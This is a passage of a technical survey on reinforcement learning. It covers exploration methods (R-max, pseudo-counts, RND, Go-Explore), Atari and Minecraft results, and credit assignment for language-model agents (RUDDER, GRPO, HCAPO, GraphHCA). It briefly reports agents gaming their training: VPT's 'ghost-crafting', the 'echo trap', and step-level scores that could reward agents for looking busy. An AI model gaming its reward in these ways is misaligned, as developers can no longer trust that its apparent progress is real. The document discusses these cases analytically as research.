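A combination lock shows how much an agent can gain by choosing its attempts well. The lock has 20 steps, and at each step one of two actions is correct. A wrong action sends the agent back to the start, and the only reward comes after 20 correct actions in a row.

An episode is one run from the start to an error or a success. An agent that acts at random succeeds in one episode out of $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. An agent that remembers what it has tried needs at most 21 episodes, because the lock has only 20 wrong actions and the agent takes each at most once. An agent with a map opens the lock on its first attempt. With 30 steps, random play takes about a billion episodes on average, while the agent with a memory needs at most 31. Each extra step doubles the average number of episodes needed to explore at random but adds only one to the maximum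 needed to explore systematically.

This saving is possible only because the lock reveals each error immediately. If wrong attempts revealed nothing, as with the secret code of 50 moves, memory would barely help. Most tasks fall between these two cases. In a game with few rewards, an agent still sees new rooms and objects, which it can use to decide what to try next.

DQN explores by acting at random on a small share of steps. Until it first opens the lock, every action has brought the same reward of zero, and the algorithm doesn't favor untried actions. It therefore does no better than random play.

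### Optimism and visit counts

R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, has the agent plan with a model of its environment in which every untried action leads to the highest possible reward forever. This optimism steers the agent toward untried actions. Once it has tried an action often enough, it replaces the optimistic guess with what it observed and plans again. In the lock, one try per action is enough, so R-max also needs at most 21 episodes. If outcomes involve chance, the agent needs more tries per action, but the total grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

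The optimistic agent failed because it kept pulling lever B in case B started giving rewards at the next step. R-max avoids this problem by assuming that an action's effects don't change over time, so a finite table of states and actions eventually has no untried entries left.

A gentler method adds a bonus to the reward, commonly $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits the agent has made to a state and $\beta$ scales the bonus. The bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first.

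Both methods fail when states rarely repeat. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in a large environment most counts are still zero when training ends. If every new screen of a video game earns the same bonus, the bonus can't guide the agent's exploration.

Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a repair in 2016. Their agent learns a density model, which gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it and $\rho'$ the probability just afterward. If the model were simply counting, with $N$ visits to this screen out of $n$ in total, the two probabilities would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving for $N$ gives the pseudo-count

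$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

A screen's pseudo-count is 1 if seeing it once raises its probability from 1% to 1.98%, and 100 if the probability rises only to 1.0099%. A screen the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count because it resembles familiar ones. Sasikumar applied the idea to screen features instead of raw screens, so that a state is familiar if its features are common.

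With a density model, the agent's exploration depends on which screens the model treats as similar. The model can easily treat two screens that differ only in whether a small key is present as nearly the same, although the key determines which doors the player can open.

### Curiosity and its distractions

Random network distillation (RND), which Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2018, measures novelty without estimating probabilities. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict these numbers from the screens the agent visits. Its predictions are poor for unfamiliar screens and improve with repetition, so the agent gets the prediction error as a bonus.

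Some earlier curiosity methods rewarded errors in predicting the next screen, so an agent might stop in front of a television showing static, which it cannot predict. RND removes part of this problem because the numbers it predicts depend only on the current screen. But the static keeps producing screens that the predictor has never trained on. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) note in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that RND can keep treating random observations as highly novel.

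Inq, the theoretical agent that explores to change its beliefs, would soon ignore the television, because more static gives it no information about which environment it is in. But Inq's calculations aren't feasible for a video game.

Predictable changes can also distract an agent if it has no control over them. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) built an agent called Wayfarer that looks for slowly changing features of its experience and learns skills that push each feature up or down. In *Freeway*, a game about crossing a busy road, the slowest feature at first tracked the two slowest cars. A skill based on it would have been rewarded for traffic movements that the player can't affect. They fixed this by also training the network to infer the agent's action from an earlier and a later screen. The slowest feature then tracked the player's position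 on the road.

### Returning before exploring

A novelty bonus gets used up as the agent collects it. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) calls the resulting problem detachment and illustrates it with an agent that starts every episode between two mazes. The agent explores half of the western maze, then happens to enter the eastern one and explores all of it. By then its network has probably forgotten the way to the unexplored half, and the agent has already collected the bonuses that could have led it back.

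Even an agent that remembers the way may not get there, because most algorithms add random actions throughout the episode. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem derailment. Suppose an agent knows every right action in the combination lock but acts at random on 5% of steps. Half of those random actions are wrong, so it completes a 20-step lock about 60% of the time and a 500-step lock about three times in a million.

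Their algorithm, Go-Explore, avoids both problems by keeping an archive of the places it has reached. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for places that it has rarely visited or that recently led somewhere new.
2. Return to that place without exploring on the way. The simplest method is to restore a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
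4. Add any new places to the archive, and update the route to an old place if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

The exploration is still random, but it starts from a much better position. If an agent in the 20-step lock could always restore the furthest point it had reached, it would need two guesses per step on average, or 40 actions in total, compared with about two million for a random player that always restarts from the beginning.

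This search produces a fixed sequence of actions that a small disturbance could ruin, so Go-Explore needs a further training phase. The agent starts near the end of the recorded sequence and learns to finish from there under noisy conditions. Its starting point then moves back step by step until the agent can play the whole game.

In *First return, then explore* (2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with count-based bonuses, despite having the same definition of a new place as Go-Explore and 50 times as much experience. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the resulting policies worked in 99% of trials. The comparison suggests that the bonus agent could detect new places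 but couldn't reliably return to them, although only Go-Explore could restore saved states.

Go-Explore's main weakness is that someone has to decide which screens count as the same place. The archive becomes unmanageable if almost every frame counts as its own place, and the algorithm discards discoveries if very different frames count as the same one. The version without game knowledge reduces each screen to an 11-by-8-pixel grayscale image with only a few brightness levels. This worked surprisingly well on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the designers had first searched for suitable settings. The 2021 version adjusts these settings automatically.

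### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which the player explores an underground pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and traps. Reaching the first key takes about 70 correct decisions, according to Lintunen and Machado, and the player must visit at least 15 of the 24 rooms to finish the first level. An average human scores 4,753 points.

DQN became famous in 2015 for playing many Atari games at a human level, but it scored zero on this game. Pseudo-counts raised the score to roughly 3,500 in 2016. By the end of 2018, the best curiosity-driven agents averaged about 11,500, and one of them finished the first level in 10% of its runs. None of these agents could restore saved states or used features designed by hand for the game.

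Go-Explore scored 43,763 in 2019 without game knowledge and 666,474 with it. Small hand-written programs provided this knowledge by reading the player's position, room, level and keys from the screen. The best run reached 18 million points. In the 2021 version, the average with game knowledge rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. By then, the main limit on scores was a cap on the length of each game.

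DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020) presented the first agent to beat the average human on all 57 games of a standard Atari set. The agent combines a bonus for screens that are new within the current episode with an RND-like bonus for screens that are new over its whole training. It trains a family of policies, some mostly exploring and others mostly collecting reward, and learns which to use as training goes on. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored about 9,400, far below Go-Explore, but it didn't restore saved states or use hand-made features.

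Agent57 needed an enormous amount of experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its results after 90 billion frames per game, about 47 years of continuous play, and compares them with results from a successor, MEME, after at most one billion. Ecoffet and colleagues also object that Agent57's evaluation was easier because the game was mostly deterministic. The stricter test uses "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of the one just chosen, so an agent can't pass by memorizing a sequence of button presses.

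### What restoring the game changes

Restoring saved states makes exploration harder to distinguish from planning. Ecoffet and colleagues report that UCT, a standard tree search, scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* even when it could try out moves inside the game program. This gave UCT a perfect model of the game, but it couldn't search far enough. The versions of Go-Explore that restore saved states have the same access to the program, so their scores are evidence of better search as much as of better exploration.

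Another version of Go-Explore in the 2021 paper addresses this by learning a policy for returning to places and playing its way back every time. With the hand-made features, it averaged 97,728 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Remembering places and returning to them therefore also works when the agent has to play every step of the way back, at least if someone has told it which features matter.

Hand-made features remain common. *TopoExplore* (2026), a successor to Go-Explore, reads the room, position and keys directly from the game's memory and detects doors by a color set by hand.

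The highest score without such features comes from Go-With-Uncertainty, or GowU, which Mhammedi and Cohan published in March 2026. GowU runs a population of players that each continue for 3 to 20 steps, mostly repeating one randomly chosen action. If a player dies, the algorithm replaces it with a copy of the survivor with the highest score, using RND's prediction error to break ties. If they all die, each goes back to an earlier saved state. Rewards are so rare that the prediction error often determines which survivor is copied, and the search failed when Mhammedi and Cohan removed this tie-breaker.

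After a final training phase similar to Go-Explore's, GowU's policies averaged 196,312 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. They averaged 101,972 on *Pitfall!*, which has only 32 treasures in 255 rooms and a maximum score of 112,000. GowU's designers made *Pitfall!* easier by treating any loss of points as a death during the search and by switching off the game's timer. But GowU dealt with sticky actions throughout, whereas Go-Explore had searched a deterministic version of the game. Learning a reliable policy from the routes took far more experience than finding them, so Mhammedi and Cohan consider exploration the easier part of their method.

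For agents that can't restore saved states, the newest results are much more modest. Wayfarer, from October 2026, learns to play from a single copy of the game. Its skills last five steps on average, and by combining a few of them it can reach the first key in a handful of decisions instead of about 70. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, it learned a skill within the first 6% of training that reaches a gun, which otherwise takes about 600 correct decisions. After 200 million frames, Wayfarer averaged 4,187 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a little below the human average, while DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, averaged 1,829.

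On *Pitfall!*, Wayfarer and DreamerV3 both averaged slightly below zero. The game deducts points for many mistakes, so an agent that never finds a treasure learns that standing still is best. Wayfarer learned to cross pits and use ladders, but these skills never raised its average score above zero.

Average scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* show how much the outside help matters:

| Agent | Year | Score | Restores saved states | Hand-made features |
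|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 0 | No | No |
| RND | 2018 | 8,152 | No | No |
| Go-Explore | 2021 | 43,791 | Yes | No |
| Go-Explore | 2021 | 97,728 | No | Yes |
| Go-Explore | 2021 | 1,731,645 | Yes | Yes |
| MEME | 2022 | 9,429 | No | No |
| BYOL-Hindsight | 2023 | about 14,500 | No | No |
| DreamerV3 | 2025 | 1,829 | No | No |
| GowU | 2026 | 196,312 | Yes | No |
| Wayfarer | 2026 | 4,187 | No | No |

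The agents had different amounts of experience, so small differences in score mean little. But every listed agent without either kind of help scores far below Go-Explore's lowest score. The best of them is BYOL-Hindsight, a curiosity method designed to cope with chance events.

Wayfarer's skills improve more than exploration. A version that used them only to explore did about as well as the full version on the games that are hardest to explore, but worse on the full set of ten. Lintunen and Machado suggest that choosing among whole skills also makes it easier to assign credit for delayed rewards.

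### Diamonds in Minecraft

Each new game of *Minecraft* takes place in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, smelt the iron, make an iron pickaxe and then find a diamond deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025) that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined sequences generated by its world model. To encourage exploration, it uses only a small incentive to vary its actions, with no novelty bonus.

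Such undirected exploration would be hopeless if the diamond were the only reward, but DreamerV3 also got rewards for items on the way to it, such as wood and pickaxes. Similarly, an agent could learn the combination lock one step at a time if each right action brought a small reward. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* that DreamerV3 relied on this hand-designed reward and played a version of the game with simpler crafting and faster mining. DreamerV3 had about 1,400 hours of play.

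*ARM-FM* (2025) tested intermediate rewards in Craftium, a similar game. PPO made almost no progress when only the diamond was rewarded, but it consistently learned the whole sequence when a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) broke the task into stages with their own rewards. Training "without human data" can therefore still rely on human knowledge, because the order of the stages (wood before stone, stone before iron) had to come from a person or from a model trained on what people have written.

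Dreamer 4 took the opposite approach and did no exploring. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It learned a model of the game from the recordings and practiced inside that model, without playing the real game during training. In tests with the ordinary controls, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of hour-long episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. A fixed list determined which item it pursued next.

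Practicing inside the model helped most with the hardest items. Dreamer 4 collected no new experience, so this improvement came from making better use of what the human players had discovered.

The two Dreamers can't be compared cleanly because they played under different rules. Mirror, an agent Ryu and colleagues published in October 2026, helps to separate the contributions. Its video model, trained on thousands of hours of human play, generates pictures of what a competent player would see next. A second network predicts which action would produce that picture. The agent tries that action with some random variation and trains on the result. If the agent can't yet mine a block, the video model keeps generating a picture of the mined block until a random variation works.

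The recordings therefore show Mirror where to go, and it only has to learn which actions get it there. In the combination lock, this would be like having a picture of each correct next position without knowing which action leads to it. The agent would need only a few guesses per step, so the total number of guesses would again grow linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially.

After about 140 hours of its own play, with no rewards and no record of human actions, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes. DreamerV3 did so in 1.7% after the same amount of play, even though it received rewards and had easier rules. Mirror's episodes were longer and let it continue after dying, but Ryu and colleagues found that it still did much better than DreamerV3 under DreamerV3's conditions. When they gave Mirror recorded human actions instead of letting it practice, it found diamonds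 in 5.5% of episodes, almost eight times Dreamer 4's rate.

This is good evidence that watching others can replace much of an agent's own exploration. Someone still has to explore, since the human players had to learn the game themselves or from someone else. Imitation can also go wrong in ways that more practice doesn't fix. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an earlier agent, VPT, that OpenAI pretrained on human gameplay and then improved with reinforcement learning. VPT fell into "ghost-crafting" instead of learning to craft items correctly. The problem didn't occur when OpenAI started from a version whose training had focused on the first few minutes of play, when people reliably make basic tools.

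Recordings are least useful after the agent makes a mistake that people rarely make. Mirror never found a diamond by practicing with its own video model. Ryu and colleagues explain that its errors often led to situations that hardly appear in the recordings, where the video model couldn't show it how to recover. They then replaced the video model with an expert agent that played on from Mirror's actual position in a copy of the game. Mirror saw the resulting pictures but not the expert's actions, and it found its first diamonds after about 80 hours of play. The expert was a version of VPT, which had learned from human recordings and then practiced for about 230,000 hours.

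## Working out which actions earned the reward

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes thousands of actions, many of which contribute nothing to the result. An agent that digs up its first diamond has got past the exploration problem once, but it still has to learn which of its actions to repeat. It can work this out by predicting what its actions lead to if it has an accurate model; otherwise it has only the record of its actions and rewards.

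### One decision in a hundred

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions in a row, each between two options, and at first chooses at random. Only decision 37 affects the reward, which comes at the end and is 1 if the agent picked the right option there and 0 if it didn't. The agent succeeds in half its episodes, so exploration isn't an obstacle.

The simplest learning rule for such a task is a policy gradient. After each episode, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

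$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, usually the average reward, which here is 0.5. The gradient is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. The factor $R-b$ is the same for all 100 decisions, so a success makes all 100 choices more likely and a failure makes all of them less likely.

Suppose each decision has its own parameter, the log-odds of choosing the first option. Ignoring the learning rate, every parameter moves by 1/4 after each episode. Parameter 37 always moves toward the right option, while the other 99 are equally likely to move in either direction. If the learning rate is small enough that the policy barely changes, after 100 episodes parameter 37 has moved by 25 and each of the others by about 2.5. At that point, the combined movement of the other 99 is about as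 large as that of parameter 37. Before then, most of the change in the policy is noise.

Luck makes this much worse. If the right choice at decision 37 raises the chance of success only from 45% to 55%, parameter 37 gains 1/40 per episode on average instead of 1/4. It then takes about 9,900 episodes for the useful movement to match the noise.

The rule is unbiased because the useless movements cancel on average, but its weakness is variance. The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, but in a neural network they aren't, because the same parameters affect all of them. Zhang therefore warns against assuming that the noise grows by a fixed multiple with the length of the task.

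### Full returns and temporal differences

An agent can reduce the noise by learning how promising each situation is, and then crediting a decision with the change it brings. One way to learn this is to wait for the end of the episode:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[G_t - V(s_t)\bigr].$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the estimated value of situation $s_t$, $G_t$ is the sum of all rewards from that point on, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. This is a full-return, or Monte Carlo, method. It has no bias because $G_t$ is what actually happened, but it has high variance because $G_t$ depends on every chance event and decision later in the episode.

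Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait. It corrects each estimate using the next one:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\bigr].$$

The expression in brackets, the temporal-difference error, is the gap between the agent's prediction before the step and its better-informed prediction afterward. It includes the randomness of only one step, so its variance is low, but it is biased because $V(s_{t+1})$ is itself an estimate.

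With accurate values, the temporal-difference error identifies which of the 100 decisions determined the reward. The value is 0.5 until decision 37 and then jumps to 1 or drops to 0, assuming that later situations still show which option the agent chose. The error is therefore +0.5 or −0.5 at decision 37 and zero at the other 99.

Getting accurate values is the hard part. An example is a corridor of 100 steps with a reward of 1 at the end, no discounting, a learning rate of 0.1 and all values starting at zero. The first episode changes only the last value, the second changes the last two, and so on, so the value at the entrance stays at zero for 99 episodes. It is still below one billionth after 500 episodes and takes about 1,000 to reach half its correct value. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the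 delay, although in this corridor it grows only in proportion to the delay.

Many practical systems use a compromise called generalized advantage estimation. It credits an action with the temporal-difference errors from that step onward, multiplying the error $l$ steps later by $(\gamma\lambda)^l$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ keeps only the immediate error, while $\lambda = 1$ uses the full return. At $\lambda = 0.95$ without discounting, an error 100 steps later has a weight of only 0.6%.

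### Moving the reward to where it was earned

RUDDER changes the rewards themselves. It trains a recurrent network on completed episodes to predict the final return from the sequence so far. If $\hat G_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the agent receives

$$c_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}$$

at that step instead of a single reward at the end. In the example of the 100 decisions, a well-trained network predicts 0.5 until decision 37 and the true result afterward, so the agent gets +0.5 or −0.5 right after the decision that mattered. The network learns from whole episodes, so the credit doesn't have to creep backward one step at a time.

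The network's predictions will contain errors, so RUDDER adds a correction at the end to make the redistributed rewards sum to the actual return. This keeps the best policy the same even if the network predicts poorly. But the errors still create spurious rewards before the end, and an agent that uses only the immediate reward will learn from them.

One of RUDDER's test tasks lasts 20 moves, but only the first two matter. The right opening loses 50 points at the second move and gains 150 at the end, while every other opening gains 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the right opening exponentially faster than temporal-difference methods. On 52 Atari games, its advantage was much smaller. It finished with a higher score than PPO, which it was built on, in 29 games and a lower one in 23. The clearest gains came in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their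 delayed rewards. In *Bowling*, for instance, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two cruder methods of redistribution. One spreads the return evenly over every step, and the other fits it to random subsets of steps. With an even spread, as with the plain policy gradient, only averaging over many episodes can show which actions earned the reward.

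Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from the outcome and works back. It compares two probabilities of the same action:

$$\rho = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The denominator is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in situation $s$. The numerator is the probability that the agent chose $a$ there, given how the episode turned out. Every successful episode contains the right choice at decision 37, which the policy makes half the time, so its ratio is 2. For any choice at the other 99 decisions, the ratio is 1. Multiplying the return by this ratio gives an unbiased estimate of the action's value if $h$ is exact. In practice the agent has to estimate $h$, and any error introduces bias. Actions that the policy rarely takes also add variance, because their ratios can be very large.

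*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the ratio with Bayes' rule. If the task ends in success or failure and each action has a predictable effect, the ratio for success equals the probability of success after the action divided by the probability before it. Hindsight credit therefore divides two predictions, while RUDDER subtracts them, and both methods require an estimate of how each action changed the chance of success.

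### Memory is not enough

Such a prediction depends on remembering the decisive action, but results in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) suggest that better memory doesn't necessarily improve credit assignment. The experiment used two versions of a maze with a long corridor, a junction at the end and a goal behind one of two exits. A clue tells the agent which exit to take.

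In the passive version, the agent starts at the clue and small penalties for falling behind push it down the corridor, so it only has to remember the clue. In the active version, the clue is one step to the left of the start, so the agent has to walk away from the junction to read it. That step brings no benefit until the last move of the episode.

Ni and colleagues define the length of a credit assignment problem as the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives. This length is one step in the passive maze and the whole episode in the active one. They compared recurrent networks with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In the passive maze, transformers still succeeded when they had to remember the clue for 1,500 steps, while recurrent networks began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. Transformers did help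 at around 100 steps, and adding layers improved their performance up to about that length but not beyond.

The agents reached the junction, so they weren't getting lost on the way. The active maze is a harsh test, though, because reading the clue doesn't help until the agent also knows how to use it. The networks were tiny by current standards and learned from scratch, so the result is a poor guide to what a large pretrained model can do. But it does show that an agent can retain everything it needs to assign credit and still not assign it.

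### One score for every token

GRPO, which compares a language model's attempts at the same task, goes back to the plain policy gradient. Attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in the attempt shares that number.

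*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out another problem with the shared average, which is that it measures the chance of success at the start of the task. Once an agent in an online shop has found the right product, it is almost certain to succeed, so clicking "buy" deserves little credit. But GRPO rewards the click as much as the search that found the product.

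A learned value estimate would fix both problems in principle, but the network has to reduce thousands of tokens to one reliable number. Training such a network at the scale of a language model takes a lot of memory and is often unstable. GRPO became popular partly because it doesn't use a value network.

Crude credit assignment can make agents behave worse on long tasks. Zhang describes the "echo trap" that the RAGEN project found, in which agents trained on a single final score settle into repeating the same safe actions. One set of experiments shows that this failure can happen, and other causes may contribute to it.

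### Finer credit in 2026

The most direct remedy is to stop an attempt partway, let the model finish it several times from that point, and count the successes. VinePPO, a method from 2025, does this for mathematical reasoning, where continuing requires only the text so far. For an agent, the developers also have to restore the environment. Running eight continuations from every turn of a 100-turn attempt adds almost 40,000 turns.

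Tan and colleagues avoid these extra attempts by using the language model to score its own actions. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. It divides this probability by the average over the attempt and uses the result as the hindsight ratio. An action with a high ratio gets extra credit on top of its GRPO score.

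The division is a questionable shortcut. The true ratio compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome, whereas HCAPO compares the action's probability with that of other actions. Suppose a routine click has a probability of 0.9 whether or not the outcome is known, while knowing the outcome raises the probability of an inspired search from 0.1 to 0.3. The true ratios are 1 for the click and 3 for the search, but HCAPO's basic formula gives 1.5 and 0.5, which reverses the order. A safeguard keeps the search from losing credit in a successful attempt, but the click still gets the bonus.

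HCAPO nevertheless had a higher success rate than GRPO in tests with the Qwen2.5-7B model. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, HCAPO succeeded 91.4% of the time, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, the rates were 73.8% and 66.1%.

The second gain looks fragile. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same GRPO figures, quoting them from the 2025 paper on another method, GiGPO. Zhu and colleagues reported a GRPO success rate of 75.4% on WebShop for the same model, slightly above HCAPO's. Their GRPO figure for ALFWorld was 73.4%, which makes HCAPO's advantage there larger.

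| Method, with the 7B model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, according to Tan and colleagues | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO, according to Zhu and colleagues | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 96.9% | 82.4% |

GraphHCA, the method in the last row, needs neither extra attempts nor a judge. It merges the eight attempts at a task into one graph, treating identical situations as the same point, and estimates the chance of success from each point. Suppose all eight attempts reach the same page, where four click one link and four click another. Three of the first four succeed, but only one of the second four does. Ignoring a small discount for longer routes, the chance of success is 50% before the click and 75% or 25% after it. The credit for a click is the logarithm of the chance after it divided by the chance before it, which is about +0.41 for the first link and −0.69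 for the second. Clicking the first link gets the same step-level credit in the attempt that failed as in the three that succeeded. The calculation takes less than 0.1% of the training time.

This works because agents in ALFWorld and WebShop often return to exactly the same situation, which rarely happens when two agents work on a large program. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) loosens the requirement for search agents by treating two searches as the same action if they return largely the same documents. When its context fills up, the agent writes a summary and cites the turns that supplied critical evidence. A turn cited in a successful attempt gets extra credit, and more if a matching turn is cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones. The extra credit disappears if a matching turn is also cited in failed attempts. A turn cited in at least two failed attempts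 and no successful ones gets a larger penalty.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches through a fixed collection of documents, Self-Credit beat the strongest rival method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test set had only 83 questions, so these margins amount to about seven and five questions. Self-Credit also led by almost 5 points on each of two other research benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the result was luck.

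Finer credit isn't always better, because a comparison at a single step may rest on only two or three attempts. Experiments on granularity-adaptive credit (GACA) tested this on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Whole-attempt credit alone reached 85.9% and step-level credit alone 84.6%, but an equal mix reached 93.1%. GACA, which gives step-level credit more weight when the model's response was less probable than usual for that attempt, reached 96.9%. Shuffling the same weights among the steps reduced this to 88.5%. The comparison is cleaner than most because little else changed between the versions, but the 96.9% comes from a single training run, at the checkpoint that did best in validation.

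### Short tests and long jobs

ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps, and WebShop only 15 in most of these experiments. In a survey that first appeared in April 2026, Zhang observes that researchers had evaluated credit assignment methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while agents repairing real software routinely take 50 to 100 or more. At that length, estimating credit for each turn takes more computation and is less reliable. Zhang expects methods to need several levels, assigning credit first to parts of a plan and then to the steps within them, but most current multi-level methods have only two.

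The published comparisons also provide limited evidence. Zhang examined 42 of the papers in full and found that only 10 gave evidence from repeated training runs. He declines to rank the methods because the papers use different models, tasks and budgets. No one has systematically tested whether a fixed amount of computing is better used for many attempts with crude credit assignment or fewer attempts with precise credit assignment.

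A transcript may not show whether an action helped. Suppose an agent retries a web request exactly when the server is overloaded, and every attempt succeeds. The overloaded attempts might have failed without the retry. Or they might have succeeded anyway, and a retry might have ruined the attempts made when the server wasn't overloaded. Retrying helps on average in the first case and hurts in the second, but the transcripts are the same if the server's load isn't visible. Zhang proves a general version of this. To find out which case is true, someone has to restore the same state and try the other action, which is a form of exploration.

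*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, finds that researchers increasingly respond to weak final scores by adding scores for individual steps, in both training and evaluation. The survey identifies a risk that the training and evaluation scores rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If a training signal rewards an agent for looking busy, an evaluation built on the same idea won't expose the mistake.

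### How much a pass or fail can teach

Dividing the credit well can't increase the amount of information in the reward. If an agent passes with probability $p$, the result of one attempt carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula, so a million tokens of work can't earn more than 1 bit.

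Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) bases an argument about the future of AI training on this limit. Ord estimates that in pretraining a model can learn about 16 bits from each token at the start and about 3 once it predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning attempt of more than 10,000 tokens yields less than one ten-thousandth of a bit per token, and an agent's attempt of a million tokens yields less than one millionth. He estimates that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

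Pass/fail feedback is least informative, relative to a correct answer, on tasks that the model usually fails. At a pass rate of 1%, a correct answer gives the model 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as finding out whether its own attempt passed. At 50%, each gives 1 bit. Reinforcement learning is therefore most informative on tasks that the model can already do about half the time.

But a bit about whether a program works is more useful than a bit about the exact wording of a web page. The pass/fail result concerns exactly what the developers want, while most of what pretraining teaches has little to do with any particular task. Ord acknowledges this, and also notes that scores for partial success could carry more than 1 bit. A pretrained model may also need only a small correction if it already has most of the necessary skills but uses them unreliably.

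The ALFWorld experiments show how small the correction can be. Zhu and colleagues report that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 4.1% of the tasks with prompting alone. In the GACA experiments, training the same model with only whole-attempt credit raised this to 85.9%. Training ran for at most 300 updates of 128 attempts each, or 38,400 attempts in all. The pass/fail results therefore contain at most 38,400 bits, or less than 5 kilobytes, though a small penalty for invalid actions supplied some further information. That is too little to teach a model English, but this model already knew English and a good deal about kitchens.

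The 1-bit limit also applies only to the reward. An agent that works for a hundred turns sees files, error messages and search results, which contain far more information than the final score. AIXI would use all of it to revise its beliefs about the environment. GRPO uses these observations only as context for the model's next action and doesn't train the model to predict them. The information shortage therefore comes partly from learning without a model of the environment. GraphHCA recovers a little of the missing information by detecting when two attempts passed through the same situation.

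Meanwhile, AI agents have become able to complete longer tasks. Ord cites measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI agents, in which the length of task they could complete doubled every seven months. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues still described the growth as roughly exponential. This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarce information would soon stop progress on long tasks. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is efficient, since better pretraining and better software around the models may explain much of it.

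Ord still expects reinforcement learning to produce deep ability in the areas developers train for, but fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. Rapid progress in software engineering fits that prediction, because it is one of the areas developers have trained for most heavily. Progress on tasks that nobody had in mind during training would be a better test.

The information argument is strongest when the pass rate is close to zero. If one attempt in a million succeeds, each result carries about 0.00002 bits on average, and GRPO's samples will almost never include a success. No method of dividing credit can help when there is no reward to divide, so the model first needs a better chance of succeeding.

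## How pretraining changes what reinforcement learning must explore

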